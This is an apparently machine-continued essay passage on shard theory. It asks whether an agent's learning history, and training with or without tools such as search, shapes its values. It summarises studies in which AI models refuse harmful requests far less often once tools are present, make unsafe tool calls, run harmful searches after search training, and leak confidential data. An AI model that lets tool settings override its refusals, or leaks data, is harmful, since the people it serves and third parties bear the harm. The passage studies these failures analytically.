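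This has two possible explanations, and both fit Martin's claim. Sighted people may have built-in responses to some sights that a pattern of pressure on the back doesn't trigger. Or they may have learned to enjoy a partner's face because it often came with affection, in which case the users hadn't had enough affectionate moments while wearing the device. If the second explanation is right, the face should become pleasant with long use at home. Few people have had the chance to find out, because blind people still don't use these devices often, as *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* notes.

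### Equal abilities, different histories

None of these people ended up with quite the same abilities as someone who had the sense from birth, so we need a hypothetical case to isolate the effect of the order of events.

Anna is blind for her first 100 meetings with a friend, then gains sight and sees the friend at the next 100. Ben, who has always been able to see, meets the same friend in person 100 times and then talks with the friend by phone 100 times. Each conversation gives Anna or Ben one unit of pleasure. Suppose they learn by a standard rule from psychology: after each conversation, the pleasure they expect from the voice, and from the face if they saw it, each rises by a tenth of the gap between the pleasure they received and the total they expected.

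| | Pull of the voice | Pull of the face |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, after 100 meetings without sight | 1 | 0 |
| Anna, after 100 more with sight | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, after 100 meetings in person | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben, after 100 phone calls | 1 | 0.5 |

By the time Anna can see, the voice already predicts all the pleasure, so she learns nothing about the face. Ben learns about both together. In the end, both can see and hear equally well, and both have had 100 conversations with the voice alone and 100 with the voice and face. But a photograph of the friend attracts only Ben. In symbols,

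P(V | C now, R, history) ≠ P(V | C now, R)

so present capabilities cannot screen off history. Real learning is messier than this rule, but some artificial agents behave similarly. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents that already valued one feature of a goal learned less about its other features.

The example is consistent with Martin's claim, which is about architecture, because Anna and Ben could have been born with the same kind of brain. But C has to be a history of capabilities, as it was for early and late signers. As with the monkeys that had never seen a face, a brain scan might help predict who likes the photograph, but only because it shows who used to be blind.

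Age is a further complication, because an adult's brain may learn less from a given pleasure than a child's does. Kendrick's fostered male sheep and goats, for example, hardly changed their preferences in three years among their own species. If S.B. got little from sight because a fifty-year-old brain is harder to change, the state of his brain affected his values separately from his abilities and pleasures. A fair comparison would need people of the same age who gained the same ability at the same time.

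### Training a model to search

Developers can much more easily control when an AI model gains an ability, because they can give it a tool, such as web search, a code interpreter or control of a computer, either during training or afterwards. Shard theory predicts different results depending on which they do. If a model searches during training and then answers correctly, the reward strengthens whatever led to the answer, including the decision to search. If developers add search only after training, the model's weights don't change, so the tool can change what the model does, perhaps a great deal, but can't give it new values.

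Suppose we reward a model for correct answers to 100 questions. It already knows the answers to 40, and a search finds the answer to 60% of the rest. At first, it runs a search for half of the questions it can already answer and half of those it can't.

| | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Searches, though it knows the answer | 20 | 20 |
| Searches and doesn't know the answer | 30 | 18 |
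| Doesn't search and knows the answer | 20 | 20 |
| Doesn't search or know the answer | 30 | 0 |

Searching earns a reward 38 times out of 50, compared with 20 for answering directly, so training will strengthen searching. But 20 of the 38 rewarded searches were unnecessary, so the model may come to search even when it knows the answer.

Now suppose we train a copy of the model on the same questions without search and attach search afterwards. With good instructions, the copy might answer just as many questions correctly. But it was never rewarded after searching, so it should be less inclined to search when it doesn't need to. We could test this by letting both models choose between answering at once and doing tedious extra work for the chance to search first. If only the model trained with search did the extra work for questions it could already answer, it would have come to value searching,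 or at least the reassurance it provides.

The way training assigns credit also affects how often a model uses a tool. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) describes a training method meant to reduce unnecessary searches. The method estimates the chance of a correct answer before and after each step and credits the step with the difference. A search that raises the chance from 20% to 70% earns a credit of 0.5, while one that leaves it at 95% earns nothing. On questions the paper's larger model could answer from memory, it searched 53% less often than a model trained with an earlier method and was more accurate. Both methods used the same final reward, so R in the screening-off formula has to include how training distributes credit among the steps. Otherwise two models with the same design could develop different habits that neither C nor R explains.

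Models don't always come to rely on a tool they train with. *VerlTool* (2025) reports that one model used a database tool less and less during training as it memorized the results, while another used search more because search results are too varied to memorize.

Training with a tool can also affect a model after it stops using the tool. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained a model that could zoom in on parts of a picture. It almost stopped zooming in as training went on, yet it finished with 59.2% accuracy on spatial questions, compared with 58.1% for a copy that wasn't allowed to zoom in during this training. Both had learned to use the tool in an earlier stage, which may be why the gap is so small. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), models trained with and without such a tool had nearly the same accuracy when tested without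 it. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the models came to prefer different things.

### The same model with and without tools

Researchers have found that giving a model tools without retraining it can greatly change its refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo et al., 2026) tested eight models on the same harmful requests in several settings. The table shows how often four of the models refused.

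| Model | Ordinary conversation | Told to act as an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Showing the models a list of tools was enough to reduce refusals. The researchers could still tell from a model's internal activity that it registered a request as harmful, but with tools present, the request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the researchers judged written replies and tool calls by different methods.

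*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in five models. When a model had refused a harmful request in conversation, it still made an unsafe tool call for a matching request in 10% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Adding safety reminders to the instructions cut this rate from 25% to 3% for one model and from 63% to 39% for another.

Adding tools can noticeably change a model's behavior, but the new capabilities don't seem to be the main cause. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 multimodal models on harmful requests that came with pictures. With tools, the rate at which the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. They then replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that always returned the original picture, so it gave the models no new ability. The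 failure rate was about 34% with either tool. Repeating the original request just before the final answer made the models refuse more often.

The simplest explanation is that the models are still averse to causing harm, but that this aversion influences their choices less when they use tools, as with Llama's moral choices about pictures. Their refusal training may have taken place mostly in conversation, and according to shard theory, a value is most active in situations like those in which it formed. However, the tools were probably not entirely new to these models, since developers commonly train models to call tools. Some of the difference may therefore come from what that training rewarded.

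Tools also affect how models spend free time. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, let 20 models write about anything they liked. The essays were very similar, and another model labelled 84% of them "contemplative". When the models could instead run code and browse the web, their activities differed much more. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The tools can't have created these preferences during the sessions, since the models' weights didn't change. The tools may have revealed differences that the essays couldn't, or the list of tools may have prompted these activities.

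### Before and after training with tools

To learn whether a tool changes values, we need to compare a model before and after training with it. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, using Qwen and Llama models that already refused harmful requests. They trained the models to use search on ordinary factual questions, mainly rewarding correct answers. The trained models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But when prompted to start searching before they could refuse, they made far more harmful searches than the originals, often several in a row. Their search-safety scores fell by up to 69%.

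This is much what shard theory would predict. During training, the models were rewarded for searches that closely matched the question, and the habit carried over to harmful questions once a search had begun. They still refused harmful requests in conversation, where training had not rewarded this habit. Yang and colleagues also found that training gradually shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with harmful searches, and that penalizing this shift during training kept the searches about as safe as before.

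The comparison doesn't show that search itself was responsible, because further training can weaken a value without any tool. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), models that had learned compassion for animals were then trained to be helpful, and afterward they scored lower on compassion than models that never had the compassion training. To isolate the effect of search, researchers would need to reward another copy of each model for answering the same questions from memory.

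The examples a model learns from can matter more than the tools. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate different sets of tool-use examples, then tested how often each copy leaked confidential information in a fictional workplace.

| Training examples | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
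| Harmless examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Examples containing harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same examples with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

All the trained copies had practised using tools, but they leaked at very different rates. Removing the harmful actions from the training examples made almost no difference, so something in the rest of the examples must have caused the leaking, somewhat as number sequences passed on a preference for cats. The test used a single version of the scenario, and the copies learned by imitation rather than reward, so the figures may not apply to models that learn to use tools by trial and error.

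To test whether order matters, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, giving one copy search only in the first half of training and the other only in the second. If both copies ended up equally capable, with and without search, but made different choices, the likely reason would be the order in which they trained with and without search.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a tool can be part of an agent's mind, whereas we have so far treated the tool and the agent as separate. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before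 he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers don't think every source of information counts as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can easily access its contents and trusts them automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary. By these standards, a model's web search is usually a poor candidate, since it returns pages the model has never seen and may have reason to doubt. A file of its own notes that an AI system reads before every task is much closer to Otto's notebook.

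The parallel holds well for capabilities. Martin thought it made no difference whether deafness came from the ear or the brain, and Clark and Chalmers think it makes no difference whether information is inside or outside the head, as long as it plays the same role. A reliable tool therefore belongs in C, but we also need to record what the agent can do without it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with an AI tool and then lost it scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Some tools do leave their users with lasting knowledge. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) gives the example of a map, whereas satellite navigation is associated with poorer spatial memory.

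The parallel is weaker for how values form. Clark and Chalmers imagine plugging a module for extra short-term memory into the brain, and argue that its processes would count as thinking just as much as if it had always been there. They may be right about thinking, but a newly added module has played no part in the rewards and disappointments that made its owner care about anything.

Yet their argument also challenges the idea that a tool attached after training can't change a model's values. They briefly suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold part of the customer's desires. Suppose an AI system reads its notes before every task, and someone adds a line telling it to favour small suppliers, which it reliably does from then on. If the agent is the model together with its notes, it has gained a value, in the sense used here of a lasting influence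 on its choices, without any reinforcement event. If the agent is only the model, its values haven't changed and the notes are part of its environment. Whether shard theory's account of how values form applies to such a system therefore depends partly on where we draw the agent's boundary.
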